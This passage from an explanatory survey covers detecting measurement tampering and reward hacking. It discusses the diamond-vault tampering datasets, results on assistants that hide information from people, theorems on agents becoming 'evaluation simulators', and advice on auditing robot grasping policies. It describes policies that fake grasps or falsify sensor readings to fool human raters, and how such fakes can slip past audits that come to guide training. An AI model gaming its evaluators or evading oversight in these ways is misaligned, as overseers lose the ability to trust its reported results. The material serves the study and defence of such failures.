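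The diamond dataset consists of short programs that change the contents of a virtual vault. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a printed list of the contents. In one fake positive, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other code falsifies the shine measurement and the list.

Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn them into detectors of fake positives without labeling any fakes. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random real success above a random fake one. In one technique, they trained a classifier to separate examples whose measurements disagreed from examples whose measurements agreed, then applied it to cases where every measurement indicated success.

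| Dataset | Main result |
|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The disagreement technique did best, but was far from perfect |
| Properties of edited text | The disagreement technique beat the baselines, but not by enough to match training on true labels |
| Correctness of short programs | No technique beat the best simple baseline |

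For the diamond dataset, the paper contradicts itself about how close the techniques came to a detector trained on true labels. The results section says none came close, but the summary and discussion say they nearly matched it.

Roger and colleagues suspect that failed tampering makes detection easier because it leaves evidence behind. Their text-editing and program datasets lack strong evidence of this kind, which may explain the weaker results. Failed attempts could also help reveal fake grasps. A policy that is learning to stop its fingers a millimeter short of an object will sometimes stop a centimeter short, which may look like a grasp from the front but not from the side. If such mismatches between views become more common, engineers could notice the problem before the policy learns to fake a grasp convincingly.

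The fakes in these datasets were fixed, so the results measure the detectors' accuracy when no policy is learning to evade them. Roger and colleagues recommend testing detectors against agents rewarded for avoiding detection. Three years later, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues still named the datasets as a model for the benchmarks they would like to see.

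### When blocking the view is harmless

A blocked view isn't always a sign of cheating. Emmons and colleagues study when an assistant that fully shares a person's goals should still hide information from them. They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the person a more informative observation.

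In one example, a person has to choose among ten versions of the CUDA software, and only the assistant knows which versions work with the other installed programs. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list, and its best option is to remove the incompatible ones. Judged as a single action, this destroys information. But if the person knows the assistant's policy, the shorter list is more useful than the full one because every version on it works.

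Emmons and colleagues prove that every such problem has a best solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. They also prove that the assistant never needs an interfering action if it knows nothing the person doesn't, or if it can freely tell the person what it knows. In practice, messages take time and people can misunderstand them.

The assistant may also hide information to learn what the person wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two similar computers, and the assistant makes one appear to have a graphics processor. The choice then shows how much the person values graphics processors, which helps the assistant choose for them later. This incentive disappears if the person acts optimally, or if the two can communicate freely.

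These results assume that the assistant already has the right goals. A policy trained on ratings may only have learned to get good ratings, so its reasons for blocking a camera may not be harmless. But banning all blocking would be a mistake, because some objects can only be grasped from the camera's side. A ban could lead to overjustification, where the policy gives up a good grasp to stay visible.

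A better rule would be to compare grasps that work about equally well and favor the one that keeps the contact in view. This only loosely follows the definition by Emmons and colleagues, because two grasps from different sides leave the hand in different positions and so don't have exactly the same effect.

### Correct feedback during training may not be enough

Friedl and colleagues study ELK with causal influence diagrams, which show how facts affect one another, what an agent can observe and what determines its reward. A new sensor for the evaluator adds an arrow from a fact to the evaluator's decision. Their example is the telescope with which Johann Galle observed Neptune in 1846. Before then, astronomers had only inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

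An extra reading doesn't help if the evaluator can't interpret it. In another of their examples, a drone sends a person its camera video and the points measured by its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Both have the same data, but the person can't make sense of the points, so the drone may get far more information from them about the objects around it. A rater could likewise be unable to interpret a detailed touch image.

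Their main results concern what they call an evaluation simulator, a system that gives the answer its evaluator would believe. The human simulator is one example. The results apply to agents that can find the best policy for their goal under any change in the environment. Such an agent will always become an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict.

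Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. This can happen when the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation that training doesn't cover and the training method has no way to favor an honest agent over an equally capable simulator. The theorem shows that such a simulator is possible, but doesn't estimate how often training would produce it.

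These theorems are about answers to questions, but Friedl and colleagues derive the second from a more general result that also covers tasks such as grasping. If raters judge every training clip perfectly, a policy that aims to hold the ball and one that aims to look as if it holds the ball earn the same reward, so those ratings can't distinguish them. Their behavior may differ only later, for example in a room where a shelf blocks the camera.

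The result doesn't rule out training methods that use more than behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. For a simple grasping policy, it may be easier to include blocked cameras and unusual rooms in training and give raters the simulator's record of what happened. This closes only the gaps that engineers think of.

### How to check a policy as it trains

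It helps to keep one view for auditing. In a simulator, the easiest audit is often to check the record of contact and lifting, if engineers haven't already used it for the reward or an overlay. Luo and colleagues caught the wrong-drawer failures this way. On a physical robot, the audit could use an extra camera or a touch sensor.

Engineers can also use the search formula to calculate how many clips to audit. Suppose 10% of approved grasps are fakes and the audit can expose half of them, so 5% of approved clips would fail the audit. Checking 59 randomly chosen clips then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If the audit has the same blind spot as the display, checking more clips will not expose the fakes hidden there.

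The audit may take little labor, but training can't use the information reserved for it. If only one sensor shows whether the fingers touch the ball, keeping that sensor out of training means rewarding faked grasps it could have exposed. In that case, it seems better to train with the sensor and audit with a different test, such as whether the ball stays in the grip when shaken.

**The camera views can change between rounds.** A policy that has learned to fool raters watching the front camera may fail as soon as they switch to a side camera. But the old fake may return if they switch back later, so mixing old and new views is safer than replacing one with another. Mixing requires more cameras, time for raters to get used to each view and, if the reward model works from video, new labeled clips for each angle. Scores may also become noisier, because some angles show real grasps poorly.

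**Collecting fresh judgments on the current policy**, as the 2017 training method already does, can help because labels from early clips may not cover a fake that appears later. It requires raters to be available throughout training, and it usually catches a fake only after the policy has started using it. If 1% of current clips contain the fake, raters need to watch 69 for a 50% chance of seeing it, whereas if half do, two clips give a 75% chance. The new judgments help only if the display lets raters recognize the fake.

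An audit loses its value as an independent check once it guides training. If engineers add its result to the reward, the policy learns to satisfy the audit. The same thing can happen more slowly if they discard every policy that fails and train another until one passes.

Suppose 20% of training runs produce an honest policy, the rest produce a fake, and the audit misses 5% of the fakes. Then honest policies pass in 20% of runs and fakes pass in 4%, so the first policy to pass has an 83% chance of being honest. That is much better than 20%, so using the audit this way may be worthwhile. But if only 1% of runs produce an honest policy, the first one to pass has just a 17% chance of being honest.

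In either case, passing the same audit again adds little assurance, because engineers kept the policy for passing it. If they also adjust the training after each failure, they may gradually steer the policy toward fakes the audit misses. They would then need to run the final check with a different held-out sensor and not use its results to choose or retrain the policy.
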